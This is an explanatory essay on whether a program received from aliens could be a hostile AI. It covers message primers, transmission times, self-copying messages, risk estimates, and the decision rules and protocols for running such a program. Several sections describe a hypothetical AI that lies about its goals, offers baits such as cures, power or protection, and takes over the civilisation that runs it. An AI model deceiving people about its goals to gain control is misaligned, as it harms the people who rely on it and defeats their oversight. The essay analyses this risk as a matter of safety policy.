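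A primer can begin with arithmetic, because the recipients can check it for themselves. McConnell gives the example of an unknown symbol in a list of true statements:

1 ? 1 = 2  
1 ? 2 = 3  
2 ? 2 = 4  
4 ? 0 = 4

The third line would fit addition or multiplication, but the second rules out multiplication. After a few more lines, there is little doubt that the symbol means "plus". A reader can work out the numerals and the equals sign from patterns too. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes an experiment in which Busch wrote a message in an invented language and Reddick tried to read it. She noticed that two strings were much more common than any others, occurred almost equally often and followed a regular order. She correctly concluded that they were opening and closing brackets. Another string appeared between identical numbers, so it had to mean "equals".

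A programming language needs little more than this. McConnell lists brackets, arithmetic, comparisons such as "greater than", ways to store and retrieve values and to define reusable procedures, and *branching*, which means doing one thing if a condition is true and another if it is false. Examples can teach branching as well. If the message states that "if 2 is greater than 1 then 5, otherwise 7" equals 5, and that the same expression with 2 and 1 swapped equals 7, a careful reader can work out the rule.

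Paul Fitzpatrick's message CosmicOS extends the idea to working programs. It uses only four symbols, for zero, one and the two brackets. The message begins with mathematics and logic, goes on to functions and simple circuits, and then defines a small *virtual machine*, a computer imitated in software. It ends with a tiny game that runs on this machine. The message is about 270,000 symbols long and compresses to roughly 25 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

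Human computers could run such programs because of a discovery that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a table of rules. To add one to a binary number, for example, it starts at the last digit. If the digit is 1, the machine changes it to 0 and moves left. If the digit is 0 or missing, the machine writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

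Turing showed that some of these machines are *universal*, meaning they can imitate any other machine if given a description of it. An ordinary computer can do the same if it has enough memory. The recipients can therefore run the alien program without building the alien computer, by writing an *interpreter* that reads each alien instruction and carries out the equivalent steps on their own machine. If every alien instruction takes a hundred of ours, the program will run a hundred times more slowly but give the same results. Edge recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned in 1970 that "instead of sending a picture of a cat," a sender could transmit "the cat itself".

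Universality doesn't guarantee that the program will run fast enough to be useful. Carrigan wondered what people would make of a signal that only a quantum computer could decipher. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one in principle, but some tasks might take it longer than the age of the universe. A sender who wanted many civilisations to run its program would presumably avoid this by writing it for simple machines.

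The recipients could also run the program without understanding it, much as people open compressed photographs without knowing how the compression works. They would need to understand a few dozen basic operations to write the interpreter, but they would learn almost nothing from this about what a program made of billions of those operations would do.

### How long would the message take to send?

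An AI would take up far more space than a primer. If it resembled today's AI models, it would be mostly weights, with a fairly short program to multiply and add them. A terabyte, which is a trillion bytes, can hold 500 billion weights at two bytes each, which is about the scale of today's larger models.

At Carrigan's rate of 100,000 bits a second, a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 8 × 10⁷ seconds to send, or about two and a half years. That would be quick for an astronomical project.

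Leech accepts Carrigan's rate, which assumes a dish the size of Arecibo's at each end. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) gives a lower maximum for microwaves, a few thousand bits a second, because signals flicker as they pass through the thin gas between the stars, although lasers could carry much more. The signal Turchin imagines needs only 100 bits a second and would repeat about once a year. The table shows how much the rate matters.

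| Content | 100 bits a second | 3,000 bits a second | 100,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primer the size of CosmicOS (25 kilobytes) | 33 minutes | 67 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Desktop operating system of 2006 (1 gigabyte) | 2.5 years | 31 days | 22 hours |
| Large AI model (1 terabyte) | 2,500 years | 85 years | 2.5 years |

On a slow link the sender would need a much smaller AI, and nobody knows how small a capable one could be. Turchin suggests sending a "seed", a minimal program that learns and improves itself after it arrives. Carrigan estimated that the human genome contains only about 0.05 gigabytes of effective information, which a link of 100 bits a second could carry in under seven weeks. But a genome also needs a womb, a body and years of upbringing to produce an intelligent adult, so the comparison may make a seed look easier to design than it is.

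Real transmissions would also take longer than the table suggests. Recipients would probably tune in partway through and have to wait for the beginning to repeat. A single telescope would lose sight of the source as the Earth turned. The sender would have to add extra data so that recipients could correct errors, since one wrong digit can ruin a program. These complications might make the transmission take several times as long. That would hardly matter to a sender prepared to wait decades for its first recipients.

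### Would the program work?

The evidence about decoding is mixed. Reddick deciphered Busch's message accurately in about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper, even though Busch had removed at least a tenth of it from the beginning. Of five undergraduates who tried for up to an hour, three found the brackets, and only two of those worked out the notation for numbers. Reddick had most trouble where the message moved from mathematics to physics. This is encouraging for anyone sending a program, because an interpreter needs the mathematics but not the physics. An offer to cure diseases would be much harder to express.

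Pictures have had a similar record. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) reports that a practice message drew 66 correct solutions in less than six weeks, about half of them from people who had worked alone. In the 1960s, the astronomer Frank Drake tested an early picture message, written as a string of digits, on nine colleagues. Only one replied, with another string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass.

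Recipients may be able to work out a message's format even if noise has corrupted part of it. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a picture that astronomers sent from Arecibo in 1974 as a string of 1,679 digits. A computer arranged the digits in rows of every plausible width, and the correct width stood out because a real picture is more regular than a scrambled one. This worked until noise had corrupted more than about 1.5% of the digits, and it tolerated much more noise when the researchers enlarged each dot into a block of 36. The method assumes that the sender is not trying to mislead the recipient about the message. The sender of a Trojan horse would deceive people about what the program does, but not about its format, because it wants them to get the program running.

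The closest thing to a rehearsal was *A Sign in Space*, an art project in which a European Mars orbiter beamed a simulated alien message to Earth in May 2023. According to the European Space Agency, volunteers took ten days to extract an image of white dots from the radio data. Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli needed another year to decode it. The SETI Institute explains that they followed instructions in the message's header and repeatedly applied a simple rule to the dots. After 6,625 rounds, the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, which the next round scrambled.

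The Chaffins could read this message only by running the sender's procedure, and they ran simulations for days without knowing what would appear. So at least some recipients would work very hard on the sender's behalf. But even though the message came from other humans, it took a year to decode, and people still debate what it means. Heller acknowledges that all these tests are limited because the people who wrote and read the messages belonged to the same species and had learned much the same science. Real aliens would be harder to understand, although nobody can say how much harder.

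The program might also have bugs. Fitzpatrick warns that CosmicOS has "bugs and rough edges", even though he could test it on other humans. One commenter on McConnell's essay, a scientific programmer for over 13 years, had often struggled to maintain colleagues' recent code and doubted that anyone could cope with alien software. Another replied that security researchers regularly work out what malicious programs do without seeing the source code, even when the programs' writers have tried to stop them.

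A sender could make debugging easier by including practice problems with answers. Every complete statement in CosmicOS is supposed to be true, so if one comes out false, the recipients know that they have misread something or that the message contains an error. The recipients of a gift can see each failure, correct their interpreter and try again for as many years as they like. Leech's blind attacker gets no such help, because nobody on Earth knows about the attack or is trying to make it succeed.

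## How likely is a hostile sender?

Someone deciding whether to search the sky needs to know how likely a hostile message is ever to reach Earth, while someone who has already decoded an alien program needs to know how likely that program is to be hostile. The answers may be very different, because most reasons for thinking that nobody is out there no longer offer reassurance once a message arrives.

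### Would old civilisations be kind?

Optimists about SETI often assume that a civilisation must be peaceful to have survived for so long. Cooper rejects this assumption in *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster and Cooper, 2020). A xenophobic civilisation might be at peace with its own species but malevolent towards others, and a planet might be peaceful only because a dictatorship runs it. Turchin makes the same point with a fox, whose cells cooperate while the fox hunts mice. He also reports the more hopeful view of Alexander Panov, a Russian SETI researcher, that most civilisations become gentler towards other forms of life as they develop. People already take care to keep Earth's microbes off Mars, although Turchin thinks they do it to protect future research.

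Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tried to estimate hostility by extrapolating from human wars. Caballero took the 51 countries that had invaded another since 1915, multiplied each one's share of the invasions by its share of world military spending, added up the results and divided by 195, the number of countries. This gave a 0.026% chance that humanity would invade an inhabited planet, or 0.028% with an allowance for uncertainty. Invasions had been getting rarer by 1.15% a year, so Caballero reduced the figure at that rate over the roughly 260 years humanity might need to become capable of interstellar travel. The result was 0.0014%, or 0.22 hostile civilisations among an assumed 15,785 in the galaxy.

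This number is hard to take seriously. If every country split into two equal halves that shared its wars and its military budget, the estimate would fall to a quarter of its value, though people would be no less violent. Caballero also estimated the risk of a physical invasion by aliens who had received a message from us, which is different from the risk posed by a message they send.

Even a reliable figure for the share of hostile civilisations would not be enough to work out how likely a message is to be hostile, because most messages come from the civilisations that transmit the most, and those are not a random sample.

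### Messages that copy themselves

Turchin thinks the loudest transmitters would be victims of earlier messages. If an alien AI behaved like the one in Moravec's story, each civilisation it took over would become a new transmitter, and the message would spread like a virus.

He estimates the effect by comparing budgets. Humanity spends less than a million dollars on sending messages to aliens, about a hundred-millionth of its resources. An infected civilisation would devote a large share of its resources to transmission, much as living things do to reproduction. If that share were a tenth, it would send ten million times as much as a healthy civilisation. So if one civilisation in ten million were infected, any message received would have an even chance of being dangerous. If 0.0014% were infected, they would send about 140 times as much as all the rest.

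A single civilisation could start a self-spreading message, perhaps by accident. Turchin imagines a harmless research program that travels as a signal, studies its hosts and reports home, until a change in the program makes it spread without limit. If civilisations are typically 100 million light years apart and the first appeared five billion years ago, there has been time for about 50 rounds of copying. Messages that failed to persuade their recipients would have died out, so one that reached us might be very persuasive.

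The argument needs several assumptions:

- A capable AI can fit into a message.
- Other civilisations exist, and are close enough to signal to one another but too far apart to travel easily.
- New civilisations keep appearing that have computers but no powerful AI of their own. Turchin calls them "naïve".
- Most naïve civilisations die out before they can spread through space. Otherwise they would fill the gaps between civilisations, and ships would do the job of signals.
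- Healthy civilisations remain about as quiet as Earth.

The last of these is the weakest, because Turchin infers the habits of ten million civilisations from ours, which has had radio for little more than a century. If only a thousand of the ten million spent a tenth of their resources on helping strangers, friendly messages would outnumber dangerous ones by a thousand to one. Turchin allows that "space effective altruists" could send friendly AI because they know that young civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

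Natural selection also favours messages that spread, which need not be harmful. A genuine galactic library could include a request to pass it on. If its readers gave 1% of their resources to the task, each civilisation would send a million times as much as Earth does now, though still only a tenth as much as an infected civilisation. Selection is therefore a good reason to expect any message to encourage copying, but a weaker reason to expect it to ruin its hosts. Turchin uses the same reasoning to play down a cruder trap, a message that tricks people into blowing up their planet, because nobody would be left to send it on.

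### Why send a message instead of a ship?

In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, people receive instructions for building an alien machine and wonder whether it is a trap. They decide that aliens who wanted to destroy life on Earth would have simpler ways to do it. This is quite convincing if the aliens are nearby, because they could attack us directly and would not need to trick us into running anything. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) cites a calculation that a one-tonne object travelling at 99% of the speed of light would hit with the force of 130 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal.

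But attackers can aim a projectile only at a planet they have already found, while a broadcast also works on species the sender knows nothing about, including those that did not exist when it began. It also reaches them before any ship could. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has worked out how much room this leaves for a hostile message.

Suppose a civilisation spreads in all directions at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, and starts broadcasting when it sets off. After *t* years, its signals fill a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, and its colonies fill one with a radius of *vt* light years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the colonies occupy *v*³ of the volume the signals have reached. The remaining share, 1 − *v*³, is a shell where people could receive the message but have not yet met the senders. At a distance of *d* light years, the signal arrives *d*(1/*v*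 − 1) years before the ships.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Share of the signal's volume not yet colonised | Signal's lead at 100 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 100 million years |
| 80% | 48.8% | 25 million years |
| 90% | 27.1% | 11 million years |
| 99% | 3.0% | 1 million years |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 100,000 years |

These shares show how much an expanding civilisation could gain by broadcasting. If its ships travel at half the speed of light, its signals reach eight times the volume that the ships do. At 99%, the signals add about 3% to the volume the ships reach, and anyone the civilisation tricked this way would soon have met its ships anyway. The chance that Earth is in such a shell also depends on how many expanding civilisations there are.

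A lot therefore depends on how fast a very advanced civilisation could spread. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that small self-copying probes could travel between galaxies at close to the speed of light, which may be the best technical reason not to worry about hostile messages. Turchin and Denkenberger list several things that might slow the probes. The energy they need rises steeply near light speed, gas and dust would damage them, and at each stop they would have to brake, build copies of themselves and accelerate again. Nobody has launched even a slow interstellar colony, so strong confidence either way would be rash.

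### The silent sky

A civilisation that wanted to reach as many recipients as possible would presumably make itself easy to notice. In *Weird question*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether astronomers would already have spotted aliens halfway across the observable universe who were using a galaxy's resources, or a thousandth of that, to get our attention. He asked only about deliberate signals because aliens who want to be noticed will use a way that takes few resources if there is one, whereas he had no idea what else aliens might want to do.

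Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, answered that people probably would have seen them. If the aliens turned a thousandth of their galaxy's mass into radio waves over ten billion years, the signal, even after crossing ten billion light years, would be about 600 times as bright as the faintest objects in a radio survey that covers 82% of the sky. An equally powerful beacon of visible light would be about 54 times as bright as the Milky Way.

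Wei Dai acknowledged that a survey could record a beacon without anyone noticing it. The radio survey is too blurred to show the exact position of each source, so an odd one might not attract attention, and the most suitable survey of visible light had covered only 35% of the sky. Christiano was still persuaded that there were unlikely to be undiscovered aliens worth looking for. A thousandth of a galaxy's resources is very little for a civilisation that owns many galaxies, and he expected that some civilisation would have been willing to use more.

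Centauri Dreams' *Into the Cosmic Haystack* (2018) is more cautious, because astronomers have searched only a small part of the range of possible signals. That point is a good reply to anyone who thinks SETI's failures prove we are alone, but it is less useful against Wei Dai's argument, which concerns a sender so powerful that nobody would need to search carefully to find its signal.

The lack of detected signals is a particular problem for the selection argument. Turchin expects stronger signals to claim more victims and so produce more copies. If so, we should see many strong signals from different directions, but he admits that "this is not currently happening".

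Barnett suggests that hostile aliens might design their signals so that only a civilisation with fairly advanced technology would detect them. Astronomers first identified radio waves from space in the early 1930s, when nobody had a computer that could run an alien AI, so a message that arrived then would have given people decades to study it and become suspicious. The suggestion is possible, but it explains away the main evidence against hostile senders, which is that we haven't detected any signals. It also assumes that the sender can predict how quickly unknown species will develop telescopes and computers. It should make people a little less sure that the absence of signals means we are safe.

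We might see the sender's colonies even if we could not see its message. Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's model of civilisations that expand and transform whatever they reach. In this model, the regions they occupy would look larger than the full moon in our sky if their light had reached us. Fast expansion explains why we see none, because the colonists arrive very soon after their light. Aliens who expand quickly have little use for messages, and we should already have seen any who expand slowly and conspicuously. Hostile messages are therefore a serious danger mainly if aliens expand slowly and their colonies are hard to see.

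There may also be no aliens within range. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying together a best guess for each step, such as the share of planets on which life begins. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* explains that this can give a very different answer from multiplying the full ranges of uncertainty. Suppose the galaxy is equally likely to contain 10,000 other civilisations or none. The average is 5,000, but there is a 50% chance that there are no others.

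### Barnett's estimate

Barnett is one of the few people to have estimated the danger numerically. He thinks there is roughly a 99% chance that at least one of the objections, such as near-light-speed expansion or the absence of visible aliens, makes the risk minimal. If they all fail, he gives a 10–20% chance that SETI will directly cause human extinction in the next 1,000 years. Together, these estimates imply about a 0.1–0.2% chance of extinction from SETI over that period.

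He warns that the estimate is fragile. Someone 90% sure of the objections would get 1–2%, while someone 99.9% sure would get 0.01–0.02%. Probably no one can tell 99% from 99.9% confidence about how alien civilisations behave. One reader who found the whole scenario implausible suggested trillionths of a per cent.

The 1,000-year period may also be misleading. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a civilisation is vulnerable only between building its first computers and building its own advanced AI, which could detect the trap. If they are right, most of the risk in those 1,000 years comes before we build such an AI. They rank hostile messages well above alien invasions, because a message could come from as far as a billion light years away and wouldn't need to be aimed at us. Turchin concludes that the conditions for an attack are "not very probable" and that the risk may be minor, but that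 precautions are worthwhile because the outcome could be extinction.

None of these low figures would apply to a message that had already arrived. Most of Barnett's 99% comes from reasons to think that nobody is in a position to send one. If astronomers found an alien program, those reasons would mostly no longer hold, and on his other figure the risk would be at least 10–20% without precautions. That would be far too high to run the program out of curiosity, but in some circumstances it might be low enough to justify a deliberate decision to run it.

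### When it would make sense to accept

If survival is all that matters, people should run an alien AI only if doing so makes humanity more likely to survive. Turchin's example meets this condition, because the AI raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 50%.

The gift might also do nothing, perhaps because of a bug. Let *f* be the chance that it is friendly and saves humanity, and *h* the chance that it is hostile and destroys it. Otherwise the chance of survival stays at *s*, so

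*g* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *h*)*s*.

This is greater than *s* exactly when

*f*/*h* > *s*/(1 − *s*).

In other words, the odds that the gift is friendly rather than hostile have to be better than humanity's own odds of survival.

| Chance of surviving without the gift | Friendly must be at least this likely, compared with hostile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 |
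| 99% | 99 to 1 |

The selection argument can be used to estimate how likely a message is to be hostile. If there is one infected civilisation for every ten million healthy ones, and the healthy ones send only friendly AI, a message is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. People should then run it only if their chance of survival without it is below 50%. With ten infected civilisations for every ten million healthy ones, that threshold falls to about 9%.

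Receiving a message could also change people's view of their own chances. Turchin points out that attacks by message work best where naïve civilisations keep appearing and then dying out. Receiving a message would therefore be evidence that civilisations like ours usually fail, which would lower *s* and make the gift more attractive. But it would also be a reason to think the gift is hostile.

The rule treats every kind of survival as equally good. But people might value survival under an alien AI that ran the world by alien standards only half as much as a future they had made for themselves. The gift would then need to offer more than twice the chance of survival to be worth accepting. A cure for every disease would be a reason to accept it.

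### Could people welcome an AI made for someone else?

Christiano also argues for accepting if humanity is likely to build a *misaligned* AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. He reasons that we are doomed whatever we do if the aliens also built a misaligned AI, but that if they succeeded in aligning theirs, it might be the only thing that could save us from ours. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* adopts this argument, though it recommends avoiding alien signals in normal circumstances.

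An AI that faithfully served its alien makers might not care about people. Christiano argues that we should be happy for it to take over Earth anyway. He appeals to the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing whose position they will occupy. Before knowing which civilisations would manage to build a friendly AI, we might have agreed that those that succeeded should take over from those that failed, since we could have been either.

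He also thinks *acausal trade* may support this conclusion. In acausal trade, parties who cannot communicate cooperate because each expects others who reason the same way to cooperate too. In a related example from Turchin and Denkenberger, if humans decide not to kill aliens, aliens who reason the same way may decide not to harm humans.

Wei Dai was sceptical of Christiano's argument, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A real sender knows that it is the sender, and an unscrupulous one has no need to honour an agreement it might have made without knowing this. The argument also treats the sender as a fairly typical civilisation that happened to succeed, whereas in Turchin's account the loudest transmitters are civilisations that an AI has already destroyed. "Doomed whatever we do" is true only if *s* is zero. If humanity has even a modest chance of making its own AI safe, running a hostile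 one would destroy that chance. Barnett expects people to be fairly successful at making AI safe, so the argument hardly matters to him.

### The value of waiting

People who decline to run an alien AI can change their minds later if they have kept a copy, but they may be unable to stop a hostile one once they run it. They could therefore store the message and run it only if a catastrophe was approaching. Turchin has such an emergency in mind when he suggests that an alien AI might be humanity's best hope.

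Suppose that if humanity is heading for disaster, there is a chance *q* that it will find out in time to run the gift. Its chance of survival if it waits is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*qg*,

which is never worse than refusing the gift for good. Whether it is better than running the gift immediately depends on how reliable the warning is. If *g* is 50% and there is never any warning, people should run the gift at once when their own chance of survival is below 50%. If they would get a warning half the time, they should run it at once only when that chance is below a third, and if they would get one 90% of the time, only when it is below about 9%. A civilisation in Turchin's position, with a 1% chance of surviving alone, should still run the gift straight away unless it is about 99% sure of a timely warning.

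Waiting may also improve *g*, because people could use the time to study the message or build an AI that could examine it. If the AI is friendly, though, waiting loses the lives it would have saved in the meantime. Waiting is probably still the better choice for a civilisation with reasonable prospects of its own, but it protects that civilisation only if everyone else who has the message waits too.

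## Would somebody run it anyway?

A decision to store an alien program and wait binds only the people who make it. If a hundred laboratories have copies and ninety-nine behave sensibly, the last one may still run the program. Whether somebody runs it therefore depends less on how wise people are on average than on how many of them can act alone and how reckless the least cautious are.

### Four baits

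Turchin describes four kinds of bait that a hostile sender might use. In the simplest, the sender admits that the program is an AI but lies about its goals, and promises that it will solve our medical and energy problems. This exploits people's wish to relieve suffering, and the lie is hard to detect because a generous sender would make the same offer.

The second bait is power over the other recipients, which exploits their distrust of one another. It doesn't have to convince many people. Once one government seems to be taking the offer seriously, the rest have to worry that the offer is real. The recipients then race to run the program, and those that check it carefully risk falling behind.

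The third is protection. The senders report that another civilisation threatens Earth and invite humanity to join a "Galactic Alliance", which requires building an installation from their blueprints. This makes refusing look reckless, and it exploits both fear and ignorance, since nobody on Earth could check whether the threat was real.

The last is access to a galactic network. To reach its databases, people have to build a more powerful receiver, which includes computers. The offer exploits curiosity, and because the work would look much like ordinary astronomy, scientists who would never agree to run an alien AI might agree to do it.

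Turchin also imagines a message that seems to be addressed to somebody else. People who thought they had intercepted a private message would be less likely to suspect a trick aimed at them. He accepts that any of these offers might be genuine, and the earlier comparison of survival odds shows when accepting one could be rational. But he expects that if tens of thousands of people had the program, somebody would run it out of curiosity even without any bait.

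### The most optimistic group decides

Somebody might run a harmful program even if every recipient cared only about the common good, and greed and fear would make that more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. The *unilateralist's curse* arises when each of several actors can do something that affects everyone, whether or not the others agree. If they all rely on their own judgement, the one with the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone.

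One of their examples is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there by the mid-1800s, but almost none did. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematical version is short. Let *V* be the true value of running the program, which is negative if running it would do more harm than good. Each of *N* groups estimates *V* with an independent random error, and runs the program if its estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, a group turns down a harmful program with probability *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one group runs it is

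1 − *F*(−*V*)*ᴺ*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and *V* is one standard deviation below zero. A single group then has a 16% chance of running the program by mistake. With four groups, the chance that at least one runs it is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. No group in this model is selfish or biased towards running the program. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

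Suppose 100 groups have the program, and each has an independent 2% chance of running it, for whatever reason. The chance that they all refuse is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that at least one runs it. To bring that down to 10%, each group's chance of running it would have to fall to about 0.1%.

But the groups probably wouldn't decide independently, because they would read the same analyses and hear the same warnings. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody produces a convincing warning. If so, each group's chance of running the program falls to 0.1%, and if not, it is 3.9%. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one group runs the program drops to 54%. That chance falls further as the groups' decisions become more closely linked.

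| How the groups decide (average chance 2% each) | At least one of 100 runs it |
|---|---|
| Independently | 87% |
| Even chance of a convincing warning: 0.1% each with it, 3.9% without | 54% |
| One chance in ten of general recklessness: 20% each, otherwise 0% | 10% |
| All make the same choice | 2% |

The number of groups able to run the program matters as much as their caution. Turchin's tens of thousands of curious people could all run it only if it worked on ordinary computers. If it needed a large data centre, far fewer organisations could run it, and governments could watch most of them.

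Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which actors in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They could pool their information, or each could allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. A laboratory about to run a program that ninety-nine others have left alone should take their restraint as evidence against running it. In one version of the model, if only one actor can act, it should do so on any positive estimate of the action's value. If two can act, each should wait for an estimate 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, a full standard deviation above zero.

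The groups could also vote. If five groups faced the harmful program in the bell-curve example, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them ran it on its own judgement, but only a 3% chance that a majority voted to run it. But a group might take part in the vote while intending to run the program whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be a case for excluding such a group. Excluding it would make the vote fairer but wouldn't stop it from running the program.

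Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. That pause lasted well under a year, whereas recipients waiting for an AI that could inspect the alien program might have to hold out for decades.

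Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to conformity themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. But the historical record can include only mistakes that somebody survived, such as the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Even if unilateral action has a good record where mistakes were recoverable, that is little evidence about an action that could end in extinction.

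### Running it before a rival does

Rivalry could lead even a cautious government to run the program. Turchin imagines that country A has received a message from the Andromeda galaxy and is trying to decipher it. Other countries hurry to build telescopes and point them at Andromeda too. Country A may swear never to run the program and beg the others not to run it either, but they cannot know whether it is sincere.

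Recent work on the race to build advanced AI describes the same trap. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the actors with the strongest reason to race are those who most fear a catastrophe and think their rival's precautions are worse than their own, which may still be inadequate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and that if several powers did so, they would be playing "global Russian roulette".

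*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race defeats its own purpose. If the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals have good reason to spy on it or attack it before it succeeds. An AI capable enough to provide that advantage is also the kind that its owners are most likely to lose control of. States that understood this would do better to cooperate.

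The argument against racing to run a powerful AI first is in one way stronger if the AI is alien. A state that builds its own AI has at least some influence over its goals, but one that runs an alien AI gets whatever goals the sender chose. If the program is hostile, it makes little difference which country runs it first. "Better us than them" makes sense only if the program would obey whoever ran it, or if one country could contain it much more safely than another.

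The argument is weaker in another way. *The Manhattan Trap* treats a secret project to build superintelligence as probably impossible because the project would be so large. But an alien program would already be built, and a government with a suitable data centre might run it without anyone noticing. A treaty against running it would be harder to verify than one against developing advanced AI, which would make joint refusal harder.

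### The rules SETI researchers have

SETI researchers have had an agreed procedure for announcing a discovery since 1989. The International Academy of Astronautics issued the current version, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), in June. It is the first major overhaul in more than 15 years, according to an Academy press release (2026).

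Under the declaration, discoverers first try to confirm a signal, ideally with the help of other observatories, and need not disclose that work until they have succeeded. They then report the discovery promptly and openly to the public, other scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations. Their report should include the data and "any detected information content". They should share all the relevant data, methods and code with the international scientific community, and keep copies in at least two places. Nobody should reply until international consultations, held through the UN and other bodies, have considered whether to do so.

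The declaration is voluntary. The group that drafted it considered asking organisations to sign, but decided to treat it as the shared responsibility of the SETI community (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025, *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*). It also contains no rule against running received code, so a laboratory could run an alien AI the day after publication without breaking any specific instruction, although the declaration does ask researchers to act responsibly towards the global community. Sending the aliens a short greeting would require consultations through the UN, but running their AI would not, even though the AI might find a way to reply.

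Turchin wrote his proposals as additions to an earlier version of the protocol. Several of them directly contradict the current one.

| | 2026 declaration | Turchin's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the source | Other observatories help to confirm the signal, so they need to know it | Known only to the discoverers and a small group of trustees |
| Content | Published with the report | Not published in full or given to other institutions |
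| Storage | At least two archives, accessible to scientists | No computer with an internet connection |
| Frequency | Protected by international agreement | Jammed by a satellite if the message is dangerous |
| Received programs | No rule | Nobody runs them or builds anything they describe |

Turchin's ban on running programs would hinder science the least, because researchers could still record the signal, decode its primer and study the program on paper. But he also wants a rule that nobody should follow any instructions in a message, which is too broad. For example, it would have stopped the Chaffins from decoding the practice message in *A Sign in Space*. A workable rule would have to allow procedures short enough for people to understand completely.

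His other measures would be hard to enforce. He estimates that private dishes one to three metres across could pick up the message if it was strong enough and their owners knew where to point them. He would therefore ban people from owning the equipment needed to download a dangerous message, which might mean confiscating many satellite dishes. Turchin thinks SETI is unlikely to be put off until humanity has its own advanced AI. Panov, the Russian SETI researcher, told him that postponement wouldn't work and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules.

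### Secrecy and openness

The main dispute over secrecy in SETI began with a worry about war. In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020), Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, summarises a paper he wrote with John Traphagan. He supposes that only about a dozen facilities in the world could exchange messages with a distant civilisation. A superpower that expected revolutionary technology from the aliens might try to keep its own access and destroy everyone else's. A dozen targets would be manageable, since coalition forces attacked more than that in Iraq.

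Wisian and Traphagan recommended guarding observatories and their staff, using lessons from places such as nuclear plants and biological weapons laboratories. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that this would probably fail and might cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. Outsiders who saw new fences around an observatory would suspect it had found something, even if it hadn't. Wright and colleagues recommend publishing data as soon as possible, exchanging staff between countries and explaining to officials why a monopoly is unrealistic.

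The two sides are closer than the words "security" and "openness" suggest. Wisian also calls for international observatories that share their data with partner countries in a way no government could interrupt. They disagree mainly about whether a state could monopolise contact, and Wright and colleagues have the better case. Large telescopes are expensive because they can do many things, but once people know a signal's direction and frequency, they can build a simple receiver for it, or convert a satellite dish, for tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

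Some of the other reassurances from Wright and colleagues don't apply to an alien library. They point out that most of the stars SETI searches are at least 200 light years away, so a useful conversation would take centuries and rivals would have time to catch up. But the library's recipients don't need to converse with the senders, because the AI is already here. Wright and colleagues also compare alien science to a textbook on nuclear weapons in the hands of medieval scholars, who could have done nothing with it. But an AI could teach the recipients what they were missing. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI is one of a few cases in which alien knowledge might give its recipients a lasting advantage.

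Cheap receivers also make a monopoly unlikely, which removes a reason for war, but they increase the danger that somebody will run the program, because more groups can get it and run it.

Garrett (2026) takes up this problem in *Beyond the Beacon*, a paper on signals with usable content. Michael Garrett chairs the Academy's SETI committee and led the group that drafted the declaration. He observes that if many people can receive the same knowledge, they will compete to decode and apply it first, and that proving a monopoly impossible does not prevent this. He also thinks earlier writers paid too little attention to companies. Some large corporations have the computing power, the AI and even the networks of ground stations to work on a signal alone, and they have no duty to tell anyone what they find.

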